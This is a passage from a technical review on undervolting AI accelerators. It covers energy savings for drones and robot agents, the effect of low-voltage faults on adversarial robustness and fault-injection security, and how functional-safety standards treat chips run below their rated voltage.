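| 1 V | None | 100% | 14.9 m | 53.2 J | 88.4% | 60 J |
| 0.86 V_min | 0.000002% | 36% | 14.9 m | 47.2 J | 88.0% | 54 J |
| 0.77 V_min | 0.025% | 29% | 14.9 m | 44.9 J | 88.4% | 51 J |
| 0.73 V_min | 0.5% | 26% | 18.0 m | 53.0 J | 79.0% | 67 J |
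| 0.64 V_min | 20% | 20% | 24.5 m | 67.8 J | 50.4% | 135 J |

The best setting, 0.77 V_min, cuts processing energy by a factor of 3.43 and flight energy by 15.62%, with no measurable drop in the success rate. At lower voltages the chip uses even less energy, but the drone takes detours and crashes more often. At 0.64 V_min, each operation uses a fifth of the energy it does at 1 V, but each successful flight uses more than twice as much as at 1 V.

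The computer uses only 6.5% of the Crazyflie's power and the rotors use the rest, so reducing the computer's energy use can't by itself explain a saving of 15.62%. The rest of the saving comes from making the drone lighter. A cooler chip needs a smaller heatsink, and a lighter drone accelerates faster, can fly safely at a higher speed and arrives sooner. Lowering the voltage from 1.28 to 0.79 V_min shrinks the heatsink from 3.26 to 1.22 grams and raises the safe speed from 4.91 to 5.43 metres per second.

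So someone who undervolts an existing drone and keeps its heatsink would save less than 5%. Raising the voltage is the natural response to errors, but a drone built with the smaller heatsink might overheat if it ran at the rated voltage for long.

Most of the saving also doesn't depend on tolerating errors. At 0.86 V_min, the network's roughly nine million weight bits contain a wrong bit on only about one chip in six, yet flight energy is already down by 11.2%. That is nearly three-quarters of the full saving. (Wan and colleagues also give savings relative to V_min, but their processing figure of 2.04 is what V_min itself should save relative to 1 V. By the V² rule, going from V_min to 0.77 V_min saves a factor of 1.69.)

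The best voltage depends on how crowded the drone's surroundings are. It was 0.76 V_min among sparse obstacles and 0.80 V_min among dense ones, because a crowded space leaves less room for a wrong turn. A fixed setting chosen for open ground could therefore be too low in a forest.

Training on the undervolted chip, so that the drone learns with that chip's own faults, allows a lower voltage. On a larger drone, the DJI Tello, 6,000 such training steps raised the success rate at 0.70 V_min from 63.8% to 84.8%. The computation for this training used 2,711 joules. The retrained drone used about 10 joules less per flight than the same drone at 0.77 V_min without the extra training, so it needs about 260 flights to save as much energy as the computation used. This doesn't count the energy spent flying during training.

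*FortiSky* (Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to groups of drones that share what they learn. For four drones at 0.74 V_min, it reports 3.73 times less processing energy and 14.6% less energy per mission. As before, the flights were simulated and the error rates came from memory test chips.

### A planner and a controller

Many newer robots use two networks. A language model, the planner, turns a request into a list of subtasks, and a much smaller network, the controller, uses the camera image to choose each movement. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied how low-voltage errors affect such a pair. Its main test system was JARVIS-1, which plays the video game Minecraft using a planner with 7.9 billion weights and a controller with 61 million. If the request is for a stone pickaxe, the planner lists what to collect and make, and the controller carries out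 each item in up to several hundred steps.

*CREATE* modelled an accelerator in a 22-nanometre process with a nominal voltage of 0.9 V and calculated how often each output bit would be late at lower voltages. The team then flipped bits in the results of the networks' matrix multiplications at various rates. BERRY left out late signals and studied memory faults, which *CREATE* omits because it assumes that error-correcting codes keep the memory free of them.

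According to the study's introduction, both networks tolerate error rates of up to about 10⁻⁷, or one wrong bit in ten million. In the detailed results, however, the planner's success drops sharply at a lower rate, near 2 × 10⁻⁸. The controller tolerated error rates up to about 10⁻⁴, at least a thousand times the planner's limit.

One reason is that the planner runs less often than the controller. It normally runs once at the start, so a wrong instruction can send the controller after the wrong thing for hundreds of steps. JARVIS-1 replans only when a subtask is still unfinished after 600 steps. The controller gets a new image at every step, so its next movement can often correct a bad one. A single planning run also takes about 50 times as much arithmetic as a controller step, which gives errors more chances to occur.

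The other reason is that the planner is a large language model, and in these models a few activations are far bigger than the rest. The model repeatedly applies normalisation, which divides a whole group of activations by their typical size. Suppose a group has fifteen values of size 1 and one of size 20. Their typical size (the root of the average square) is 5.1. If a fault turns one of the small values into another 20, the typical size rises to 7.1, and every correct value comes out 29% too small. The controller has no such extreme values, so a fault shifts its normalisation much less.

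### Three remedies

The first remedy is a range check. The designer records how large the results of each multiplication normally get, and a comparator at the edge of the multiplier array replaces anything larger with zero. Zero is usually wrong too, but much closer to the right value than a number with a flipped high bit. At an error rate of 10⁻⁵, this raised the planner's success at making a wooden pickaxe from 0% to 85%. The comparators add about 0.1% to the chip's area and power. On an FPGA, a team that designs its own accelerator could add them in the programmable logic.

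A range check can't catch an error that is no bigger than the planner's legitimate extreme values. The second remedy therefore removes those extremes by mixing the activations. For two values a and b, the mixed values are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, so 20 and 0 become 14.1 and 14.1. Mixing the group of sixteen above in a similar way gives values of about 5 each. The sum of the squares doesn't change, so normalisation still divides by 5.1, but the range check can now use a much lower limit. If that limit is 10, an error that passes the check makes the other values at most 8% too small.

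The mixing adds no computation at run time, because the designer builds it into one layer's weights in advance and its reverse into the next layer's. With both remedies, the planner still worked almost normally when one bit in a hundred was wrong.

The third remedy changes the controller's voltage during the task. While the Minecraft player wanders about looking for a tree, many movements are equally good, and an error does little harm. Chopping the tree takes a precise sequence of actions that one error can spoil. Xie and colleagues measure the difference by the entropy of the controller's choice:

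H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability it gives to action i. H is zero if the controller is certain of one action and highest if it rates all actions equally. A very small extra network predicts H from the image, and a regulator lowers the voltage when H is high.

Lowering the voltage whenever a controller rates all actions equally suits Minecraft better than a street. The ratings may be equal because all the actions are harmless, or because the controller doesn't recognise what is in front of it. In the second case, the system would lower the voltage when it met an unfamiliar obstacle, which is when errors are especially dangerous.

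An FPGA could adjust its voltage fast enough for this system. The system changes the voltage once every five steps, or every 167 milliseconds at 30 images a second, and the controller that Ben Ahmed and colleagues built needs only 2.3 milliseconds. But the small predicting network has to run at the rated voltage to be reliable, and most FPGAs power all their logic from one rail, so lowering the voltage for the rest of the logic would lower it for that network too.

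### What the saving is worth to a robot

Across eight Minecraft tasks, the three remedies together cut the energy for computation by 40.6% on average without lowering the success rate. The range check contributed 11.1 percentage points, the mixing 18.8 and the changing voltage 10.7. Reading and writing memory also uses energy, so the saving for a whole chip is smaller, at 29.5% to 37.3%.

From this saving, Xie and colleagues estimate 15% to 30% more battery life, assuming that the computer uses at least as much energy as the motors. They cite a four-legged robot whose computers draw over half of its power. On the Crazyflie, whose computer draws 6.5% of the power, the same chip saving would add little more than 2% to battery life, unless the designer also removed weight.

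The 40.6% saving should not be added to the savings measured on FPGAs. In the simulated circuit, errors appear at 0.85 V, only 50 mV below nominal, so almost all of the saving comes from tolerating errors. The ZCU102 ran at up to 280 mV below nominal before its accuracy fell, and used 62% less energy per image. *CREATE* does not show how much lower the voltage of a real FPGA could go beyond that point.

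Results from an older method also show why energy per task is the better measure. ThUnderVolt, which skips a product when a signal is late, saved energy on image classifiers. But in Minecraft at low voltage, it made the player take so many extra steps that total energy use rose.

Language models that act through software can waste energy in the same way. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) flipped two bits in a single weight and let the model carry out whole tasks. In a smart-home test, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the model produced 51% more text on average. If energy use grows in proportion to the text, this increase would reduce a 40% energy saving to about 10%. Most of the extra text came from runs in which the model repeated one word fragment until it reached its limit.

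Those runs are at least easy to detect. In another test, models that issued a badly formed command sometimes retried when the command had no effect, and they recovered from between 3% and 26% of such errors, depending on the model. Rubey and colleagues also found well-formed commands that contained a wrong number, which a robot's controller would carry out.

### What a success rate leaves out

BERRY and CREATE measure safety by the share of tasks completed. A drone that stops short of its destination and one that flies into a person each count as one failure. BERRY's drone fails 11.6% of the time even with no faults. If undervolting turned half of its harmless failures into dangerous ones, the success rate would stay the same.

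Small changes are also hard to detect. BERRY's published rates are consistent with 500 flights per setting, and with that many flights, chance alone can move a rate by almost three percentage points. Each *CREATE* result comes from 100 or more runs, so chance can move it by up to about six points.

In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connected the open-source driver assistance system OpenPilot to a driving simulator and recorded separately how often the car followed too closely, left its lane, hit the car ahead or hit something at the side. Without faults, the car left its lane in 1% of runs and never crashed. Flipping two randomly chosen bits made almost no difference. But when the team searched for the most harmful bits and flipped them at the most dangerous moments, 24.5% of runs ended in a forward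 collision and 61% in a side collision.

The harmless result for random bits is weak evidence that undervolting is safe, because low-voltage memory can contain thousands of wrong bits that stay wrong for the whole trip, including its dangerous moments. The testing was also brief, since even 400 one-minute runs cover less than seven hours of driving.

### Tests with physical machines

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a real robot arm that places a block in a bowl. Its neural network turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. The arm succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with correct weights and in 16 of 20 after the team changed 100 random bits in software, a difference well within chance. When they changed 100 deliberately chosen bits instead, it failed every time. In simulation, chosen flips that changed each movement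 modestly still made the task fail, because the deviations added up over about 200 steps.

The random test is reassuring about an occasional stray error, such as one caused by radiation, but much less so about undervolted memory. Models of this type have about 3.3 billion weights, so 100 flips would affect roughly one in 260 million bits. At the rate measured on the VC707 at its crash voltage, millions of bits would be wrong.

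Other recent tests include more of the real hardware. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a driving-system test bench that flips bits in processor and graphics-chip registers while the car drives through a simulated scene. *FATCAT* (2026) reports an experiment that deliberately disturbs the small computer controlling a robot arm. Neither uses an undervolted FPGA.

The equipment for such a test now exists. *AccelMPC* (Grillo and Plancher, 2026) mounted an AMD Artix-7 FPGA on a Crazyflie, the drone that BERRY simulated. The 6-gram board calculates the drone's control commands 1,000 times a second, fast enough to dodge a moving obstacle. It solves an optimisation problem instead of running a neural network, but the paper cites an earlier project that ran a neural-network controller on an FPGA aboard the same kind of drone in flight.

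Their design would also suit an undervolting experiment, because the safety logic and position estimate run on a separate microcontroller. An experimenter could lower only the FPGA's voltage and let the microcontroller take over if the commands stopped or became implausible. The microcontroller would have to react within a few milliseconds. At 1,000 commands a second, the drone receives two or three more commands, possibly wrong ones, in the 2.3 milliseconds it takes to raise the voltage.

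## Do low-voltage faults weaken or strengthen security?

Undervolting probably weakens security more than it strengthens it. Low-voltage faults can make it harder to fool a neural network with an altered image, but most of the evidence involves attackers who couldn't study the chip. A smaller voltage margin makes a chip easier to disturb on purpose, and if software can change the voltage, an intruder could misuse that control.

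### Using faults against altered images

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. Changes too small for a person to notice can make a network read a stop sign as a yield sign. To find these changes, an attacker usually calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel affects the score for the wrong answer. The attacker then nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the score, and repeats the process many times. The finished image relies on many tiny effects adding up in the right way, which is probably why a few arithmetic errors can spoil the attack without changing the network's answer for an ordinary image.

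*Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021) presents two defences built on this idea. The first, correction, runs the network on each image once at low voltage and accepts the answer. The second, detection, runs it at the rated voltage, then again at low voltage, and rejects the image if the two answers differ. To keep classifying normal images correctly, the device first retrains the network briefly with the device's own faults present, using fewer than 0.6% of the original training images.

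The following table gives the results for VGG16, a network that classifies photographs, averaged over ten attacks. Each fault flipped half the bits in the affected number.

| Version | Normal images handled correctly | Altered images detected | Altered images corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults only | 77% | 92% | 18% |
| Faults and ordinary retraining | 93% | 87% | 51% |
| Faults and the full method | 90% | 92% | 52% |

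The full method retrains the network on its own probabilities for every class, not just on the right label. With DenseNet, a network for small colour pictures, the method detected 77% of altered images on average.

With the full method, VGG16 mishandles about one normal image in ten. At 30 images a second, the detector would reject about three normal images every second. If one image in a thousand were altered, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would come from an altered image.

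Retraining, rather than the faults, may be what exposes most of the altered images. Detection compares the original network with the retrained one, and an image designed to fool the first may not fool the second, even without faults. Raising the error rate a hundredfold, from 0.02% to 2%, increased average detection on VGG16 only from 81% to 97%. Running the retrained network at the rated voltage would show how much the faults add.

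### What happened on the real board

Majumdar and colleagues lowered the logic voltage of a ZCU104 board running an accelerator with 256 multiply-and-add units. Between 0.660 and 0.648 V, the program that controlled the accelerator crashed frequently, which they attribute to a supply rail that the processor shares with the FPGA logic. They therefore flipped bits in the multipliers' results instead and did most of the evaluation in software, so the detection rates are for injected faults rather than faults caused by low voltage.

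The energy figures do come from the undervolted board. At 0.660 to 0.652 V, processing an image took 28% to 33% less energy than at the rated voltage. Correction keeps this saving, but detection also needs a run at the rated voltage, so it uses about 70% more energy than an unprotected network and takes twice as long.

No measurement shows that the energy saving came with a working defence. Tahmasivand and colleagues tested a graph classifier with a different circuit on the same type of board, and its output was still correct to the last bit at 0.65 V. If the multipliers in this accelerator also worked correctly at 0.66 V, the board was saving energy without producing any faults that could disturb an attacker.

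### An attacker who knows about the defence

Random errors make each gradient slightly wrong, but an attacker can calculate it many times and take the average. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) applies this method, called expectation over transformation, to randomised defences:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))]

Here x is the image, t a random disturbance, f the network's score, ∇ the gradient and E the average over all disturbances. The equation means that averaging the gradients from many noisy runs gives the gradient of the average score, which the attacker needs. Averaging 100 runs shrinks independent random errors to about a tenth of their size.

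Averaging has worked well against defences that add randomness in software. In *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), it succeeded almost 80% of the time against one earlier random-noise defence and 70% against two others. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Yuezhang and Wei (2025) review tests of DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it up with an image generator. Its creators reported 70.64% accuracy under attack on small colour pictures. Accuracy was 46.84% in a later test that used averaging and more exact gradients, and 16.8% in a third test that controlled the randomness.

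Randomness also helps an attacker who keeps trying. If a randomised network classifies an altered image correctly 90% of the time, the chance that it does so in all of ten independent attempts is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) compared three randomised defences with versions that used fixed noise. Two were about equally robust either way. The accuracy of the third, DiffPure, fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed noise pattern but stayed at 88% when it alternated between three.

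Majumdar and colleagues tested their defence against two attackers who knew about it. One added random noise to the network while creating the images, and the other developed the attack on a simulated device with different faults. The defence detected 88% to 100% of the first attacker's images and 81% to 100% of the second's, depending on the error rate. But neither attacker had access to the target chip, and the paper doesn't mention averaging over many noise patterns at each step. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends also attacking a randomised defence with its randomness fixed, because an attack that fails even then probably isn't working.

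Much of the randomness in an undervolted chip may stay constant over time, since many low-voltage faults recur in the same places. Majumdar and colleagues rely on this when they retrain the network for one chip's faults. An image designed to fool one car may therefore fail on another whose chip has different faults, but an attacker who can experiment with the target chip for long enough can learn its fault pattern.

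Hardware errors may still offer some protection against such an attacker. Lammie, Büchel and colleagues attacked a real chip that calculates with electrical currents and is naturally noisy (*The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, 2024). Full access to the chip made the attacks more effective, but they still succeeded less often than attacks on an ordinary digital accelerator. In simulations, fixed noise protected the network as well as changing noise did, so repeatable errors may still help. The noise lowered accuracy on normal images by about four percentage points.

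*Defensive Approximation* (2020) builds small errors into the multipliers. Attackers with full access still succeeded, but the mean squared change they had to make to the images was three or six times as large, depending on the attack. These results come from a small number of images. Late signals on an FPGA also differ from either kind of error because they often hit the highest bits, where they reduce accuracy on normal images more.

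### Undervolting only during training

In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) undervolt the hardware during training, then run the trained network at the rated voltage. The trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, so an attacker has no randomness to average away.

The team trained three small image classifiers, LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3, on an RTX 3090 graphics card. It lowered the voltage from 1.031 V to 0.806 V, or 0.837 V for VGG-6, and kept the clock at 1,980 MHz. It trained each network with and without adversarial training, which adds altered images to the training data, then attacked the finished networks with full knowledge of them. The undervolted versions were more accurate under attack in every comparison. The gains, which the paper shows only as curves, were noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest network.

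The reported power savings are 38.8% for LeNet and MobileNetV3 and 33.9% for VGG-6. The V² rule gives almost the same values, 38.9% and 34.1%, so the reported figures may be calculated rather than measured, or may cover only the processor and not the card's memory and fans. The savings apply to training, not to the device that later runs the network.

It is also unclear how the faults would produce the improvement. The team had to repeat a multiplication a billion times to make the faults measurable, and nearly all the flipped bits were in the part of a floating-point number that holds its fine detail. Faults this small hardly changed a trained network's accuracy, but Omidi and colleagues suggest that they add up over millions of training steps. It would help to repeat the training at the rated voltage with different random starting weights, and to test equally small errors added in software.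 Without those tests, it's hard to rule out chance. The result is also weak evidence about an FPGA that computes with 8-bit integers.

### Less margin against deliberate disturbance

The average ZCU102 has 280 mV to spare at its rated voltage, but only 145 mV when run at 715 mV, the earlier margin budget's setting for individually tested boards. A disturbance that has no effect at the rated voltage can therefore cause errors or a crash in an undervolted chip.

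Researchers have induced faults in neural-network accelerators through power supplies shared with other circuits. *Multi-Tenant Cloud FPGA* (2022), a survey, concludes that FPGAs shared by several customers are vulnerable to such attacks. Stutz and colleagues list malicious voltage reduction among the threats to accelerators, and they train networks to withstand a limited number of deliberately chosen bit errors as well as random ones. In the driving simulation described earlier, random bit flips had almost no effect but carefully chosen ones caused collisions, so a network's tolerance of random faults is weak evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

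### Locking the voltage

The simplest protection is to stop software from changing the voltage. In 2019, researchers told Intel that software that can do this could undermine SGX, a protected area of its processors for sensitive data. Intel (2019) released firmware updates that lock the voltage at its default settings, and says it knows of no real-world use of the flaw.

*Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024) points out in its survey of these attacks that locking the voltage gives up some energy savings. It cites work in which slight undervolting made processors 11% more efficient, or up to 20.8% with adapted software. One compromise for an FPGA is to measure each board at the factory and lock it at its own reduced voltage. Based on the earlier margin budget, this saves about 70% as much energy as adjusting the voltage continuously.

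A lock on voltage changes has to cover every route to the regulator. *PMFault* (2023) shows that Intel's fix did not protect some server boards, because commands could still reach the regulator through a separate management connection. Restricting those commands in software was not enough either, because the underlying problem was that the regulator had no hard-coded voltage limit.

Some regulators now offer stronger locks. The data sheet for Texas Instruments' *TPS546B25* (2025) lists lock settings that make the output voltage and its fault limits read-only. Texas Instruments' *TPS546C25* (2024) has a mode that blocks every command except voltage changes until the power is switched off and on. In that mode, a controller could still adjust the voltage within fixed limits, as long as the regulator enforces a minimum as well as a maximum. The system would need to set the lock at every start,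 before running less trusted software.

A separate circuit can also check each request to change the voltage. *Do Not Trust Power Management* describes a proposed coprocessor that draws 10.5 mW and passes on only the voltage settings it predicts to be safe. Alternatively, a program can regularly read the voltage setting. This slows the processor by only 0.28% on average, but a fault can occur between two readings.

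### Voltage sensors

Zynq UltraScale+ chips, including those on the ZCU102 and ZCU104, have built-in voltage and temperature monitors. Their alarms can interrupt the processor, according to Xilinx's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC AMS*, but the designer has to configure them. AMD's *ALARM_LOWER_VCCINT (PLSYSMON) Register* (2025) lists the low-voltage threshold for the FPGA logic as zero after a reset, so the alarm presumably never goes off.

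The response to an alarm also has to suit the machine. AMD's *csu_tamper_7 (CSU) Register* (2025) lets a designer choose to have the chip enter a secure lockdown and erase a stored key after a voltage event on one of the processor's supplies. This protects secrets, but a drone in flight would lose its computer, so it would need a backup controller with its own power supply.

Undervolting leaves less room for the alarm threshold. At an operating voltage of 0.85 V, a designer could set the threshold at 0.75 V, which is 100 mV below the operating voltage and 180 mV above the ZCU102's average V_min. At 0.60 V, the threshold has to fit within the 30 mV between the operating voltage and V_min, where normal voltage variation may trigger the alarm.

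Sensors also drift. Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *NonSense*, aged a Spartan-7 FPGA for 535 hours at 85 °C and 20% above its rated voltage. One delay sensor, a ring oscillator, slowed by 2.6%, but another's reading fell by 44%, mostly in the first 100 hours. After 36 hours, the chip's built-in temperature sensor returned a code that means −273.15 °C without triggering an alarm. Cetin and colleagues recommend checking separately that the sensors still work, and limiting recalibration so that an attacker can't gradually shift what counts as normal. They also warn that a protective circuit that needs the chip's clock may never respond if a disturbance stops the clock.

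### Keeping other users' circuits away

A cloud provider can scan a customer's design for suspicious circuits before loading it, much as antivirus software scans a program. *Do Not Trust Power Management* notes that scanning also blocks some legitimate designs and can miss new kinds of attack. Another approach is to watch for voltage drops and disable the circuit responsible. This can prevent a crash but not the errors that come before it.

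Separate regulators would isolate users better, but most FPGAs power all their logic from one rail, so separate regulators usually require separate chips. For a machine that can hurt people, the safest arrangement is to keep untrusted circuits off the undervolted FPGA. Untrusted circuits include less critical functions from other suppliers, because a bug in one could cause a sudden current draw as easily as an attack could.

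### Checking the results

Checksums can catch arithmetic errors whether an attacker, low temperature or an ageing transistor caused them. They also have far less overhead than some other defences. *Do Not Trust Power Management* cites a method for Intel processors that inserts extra instructions to catch deliberate faults and adds 148% to the running time. As with duplicated accelerators, the checking circuit is safest on its own power supply.

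But a checksum would reject the errors that the undervolting defence relies on. *Stochastic-HMDs* (2021), which uses simulated faults to apply the same idea to malware detectors, leaves errors uncorrected for this reason. The two-pass detector can't replace a checksum, because it can't distinguish an altered image from a disturbed power supply, and it misses any fault that leaves the answer unchanged. A designer who has to choose should keep the checksum and deal with altered images through adversarial training, which doesn't depend on faulty hardware.

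## What do functional-safety rules require of a chip run outside its rated voltage?

Functional-safety rules allow a company to run a chip below its rated voltage if it can show that dangerous failures will be rare enough. Much of the evidence for this normally comes from the chip's manufacturer, which tested the chip at its rated voltage, so a company that undervolts the chip has to produce that evidence itself. Testing alone would take far too long, so a convincing safety argument has to rely mainly on another part of the machine that runs at its own rated voltage.

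### What the data sheet allows

In the April 2018 edition of its data sheet, AMD permits a logic voltage of 0.825 to 0.876 V for most Zynq UltraScale+ chips. The -2LE and -1LI grades may also run at 0.698 to 0.742 V. AMD doesn't guarantee that a chip works outside these ranges. AMD's *Available Speed Grades and Operating Voltages* (2025) lists the same nominal voltages for these grades. AMD revised the data sheet again in July 2026 (*DC Input and Output Levels*, 2026), so a designer should check the latest edition.

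| Logic voltage | Significance |
|---|---|
| 0.825 to 0.876 V | Permitted for most grades, including the ZCU102's |
| 0.715 V | Margin budget for individually tested boards |
| 0.698 to 0.742 V | Permitted for -2LE and -1LI only |
| 0.680 V | Below this, the chip may lose configuration data |
| 0.650 V | Margin budget with continuous adjustment |
| 0.570 V | Average V_min on the ZCU102 |

At 570 mV, the ZCU102 was running 255 mV below its permitted minimum and 110 mV below 0.68 V, the level below which AMD warns that configuration data may be lost. The three boards evidently kept enough of their configuration to classify images normally at their V_min, so the 0.68 V limit is probably conservative. But three boards are too few to show that no chip will lose part of its configuration.

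The approved low-voltage grades also restrict temperature and speed. At 0.72 V, the -1LI grade is rated down to −40 °C, but the -2LE grade only down to 0 °C. According to AMD's *DSP48 Slice Switching Characteristics* (2025), the DSP blocks of a -1 chip run at up to 600 MHz at 0.72 V, compared with 645 MHz at 0.85 V. The accelerator on the ZCU102 ran its DSP blocks at 666 MHz, so it would have to run at least 9.9% slower on a -1LI chip at 0.72 V. The BRAM supply stays at 0.85 V in both grades.

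AMD lists the automotive -1Q grade of this family at 0.85 V only, but in the related Artix family it released an automotive chip, the XAAU7P, for production at 0.72 V in May 2024, according to AMD's *Revision History* (2025). For some newer Versal chips, AMD's *Recommended Operating Conditions* describes a grade that starts at 0.725 V and then uses AMD's voltage-scaling drivers. A company can therefore buy chips that the manufacturer supports at a reduced voltage.

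### What the reliability figures measure

In Xilinx's *Device Reliability Report* (2022), the failure rate for the 16-nanometre UltraScale+ family is 12 FIT, or 12 failures per billion hours. Xilinx ran 377 chips in ovens at 125 °C or more and at maximum supply voltage, for a total of 579,000 hours, and none failed. It counts this as 1.02 million hours at exactly 125 °C, then estimates how many hours of normal use they represent. With no failures, its formula reduces to

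FIT = −ln(1 − confidence) × 10⁹ / (test hours × A)

A = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

A is the acceleration factor, or how many times faster a chip wears out in the oven than in normal use. Eₐ is the activation energy of the ageing processes, which Xilinx assumes is 0.7 electronvolts, k is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvin. For normal use at 55 °C, A is about 78, so the test is equivalent to about 79 million hours of use. Xilinx uses a confidence level of 60%, which gives 12 FIT. At the more common 95%, the same test would give 38 FIT.

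This figure is for chips that break or wear out. High voltage and heat speed up wear, and AMD's *Reliability Monitor Program* (2025) still specifies the maximum supply voltage for these tests. The tests don't show whether signals would arrive on time at 0.57 V. Engineers can't test an undervolted chip the same way either, because a warm chip makes fewer low-voltage errors than a cold one, and an oven would hide the faults.

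AMD's radiation figures also come from measurements at typical supply voltages. *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* gives 15 flipped bits per billion hours for each megabit of BRAM, mainly from neutrons, plus 7 from alpha particles. For the ZCU102's 32.1 megabits, that is about 700 flips per billion hours. In configuration memory, about one flip in 20 makes a typical design malfunction. The rates at 0.57 V should be higher, as in the server-processor test described earlier, but nobody seems to have published them for this chip.

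### How the standards treat hardware faults

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts its approach to road vehicles. Both separate random faults from systematic ones. A random fault comes from a physical process in the hardware, such as wear, and occurs at an unpredictable time, but engineers can estimate how often such faults occur and add up the rates. A systematic fault has a definite cause in how people designed, made or operated the system. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* describes systematic faults as ones that only a design change can fix, and gives insufficient testing as an example.

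The standards set numerical limits for random faults. The limits below apply to dangerous failures of a complete safety function, such as automatic braking, from the camera to the brakes. The AI chip can account for only part of each limit.

| Field | Level | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Industry (IEC 61508, continuous use) | SIL 2 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Industry (IEC 61508, continuous use) | SIL 3 | Fewer than 100 |
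| Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | ASIL B and C | Fewer than 100 |
| Road vehicles (ISO 26262) | ASIL D | Fewer than 10 |
| Large aircraft | Catastrophic failure | Fewer than 1 |

Safety integrity levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4 in industry and from ASIL A to ASIL D in vehicles, and SIL 4 and ASIL D have the strictest requirements.

A component can have more faults than the limit if the system catches most of them. Diagnostic coverage is the share of the dangerous failure rate that a check detects, and both standards treat 99% as high. The rate that remains is

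λ_remaining = λ × (1 − coverage)

With a limit of 10 FIT and 99% coverage, the accelerator may have at most 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours before its checks catch any, or one in 114 years of continuous operation. An accelerator that produces one wrong image an hour has a failure rate of a billion FIT. If every wrong image were dangerous, the checks could miss only one in 100 million. If only one wrong image in 1,000 were dangerous, they could miss only one dangerous image in 100,000. No check described so far has shown coverage near that, so this arithmetic practically rules out the critical region for a function the machine depends on. Even in the masked region, a designer would have to prove that the faults stay harmless for every image, including untested ones.

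Adding a second accelerator helps only when the two don't fail together. Suppose each fails dangerously 1,000 times in a billion hours. If the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a trillion hours. If 5% of the failures had a common cause and affected both at once, the pair would fail 50 times in a billion hours, and these shared failures would account for nearly all the remaining risk. The common-cause share could be much larger for two undervolted copies on one supply rail.

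New editions of both standards are being prepared. The IEC (International Electrotechnical Commission) published the current edition of IEC 61508 in 2010. Voting on the third edition of part 2, which covers hardware, closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists it as "in development". The new edition adds requirements on common-cause failures and diagnostic functions, and moves the rules for chips into a separate part, IEC 61508-2-1.

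That part runs to more than 100 pages, compared with about 27 pages of chip-related material in the 2010 edition, according to the certification company exida. It also clarifies the restrictions on using standard chips (those the maker did not develop for safety) in a safety system. exida expected publication in late 2026 or early 2027.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies. A 12-week ballot on a draft of part 8 began on 14 October 2026 (ISO, 2026), so it should end in early January 2027.

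Neither standard is automatically a legal requirement. The consultancy Gofore (2025) notes that IEC 61508 is not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it doesn't by itself create a legal presumption that a product is safe. Customers and certifiers often insist on it anyway.

### What the chip's certificate covers

In 2018, exida rated the Zynq UltraScale+ family as capable of SIL 3 with a hardware fault tolerance of 1 (Xilinx, 2018). This means that the safety function survives any single hardware fault, which usually takes two channels. According to Elettronica Plus' *AMD* (2022), the certification later expanded to the programmable logic, where an accelerator would run. AMD advertises ASIL C certification for the automotive version.

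Such a certificate normally applies only if the customer follows the conditions in the chip's safety manual. Those conditions are unlikely to allow a voltage that the data sheet excludes, but a company that wants to rely on the certificate below 0.825 V should ask AMD and the certifier.

The safety analysis for these chips can change even at the rated voltage. In October 2023, AMD updated the safety analysis and software to reflect the chips' capabilities correctly and to resolve several issues, according to AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale+ and Zynq UltraScale+* (2023). A customer who undervolts a chip has to do a similar analysis with much less information about its circuits than AMD, which designed it.

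### Are low-voltage faults random or systematic?

Neither standard seems to have been written for deliberate undervolting, so an engineer has to reason from the definitions. A late signal at 570 mV fits the definition of a systematic fault quite well, because nothing has broken, somebody chose the setting that causes it, and raising the voltage removes it.

One could also argue that these faults are random. Which memory cells are weak depends on tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can predict, and a chip that works at first may start to fail years later because its transistors have aged. From the outside, this looks like random failure. Ageing is also the kind of physical process that the definition of random faults is meant to cover.

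The most sensible answer is probably to divide the faults by cause:

- Late signals and weak cells are systematic. If they appear, the voltage was too low for that chip at its current temperature and age.
- Bits flipped by radiation remain random, but at a higher rate than AMD publishes.
- A drifting or broken voltage regulator is a random fault in another component, and the smaller margin makes it more likely to cause errors in the accelerator.

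The choice matters because the standards don't let a company assign a failure rate to a systematic fault and add it to the total. The company has to show that it avoided the fault or that the system controls it. It therefore couldn't justify undervolting by arguing that it "adds only 5 FIT".

A failure rate would also be misleading, because FIT calculations usually assume that failures are equally likely at any hour. Suppose 10,000 machines each run for 2,000 hours a year. During one hour of an unusually cold morning, 100 of them make a dangerous error, and none does at any other time. The yearly average is 5,000 FIT, but the rate during that hour is 10 million FIT. Because the errors happen all at once, the people who have to respond are also least able to help everyone.

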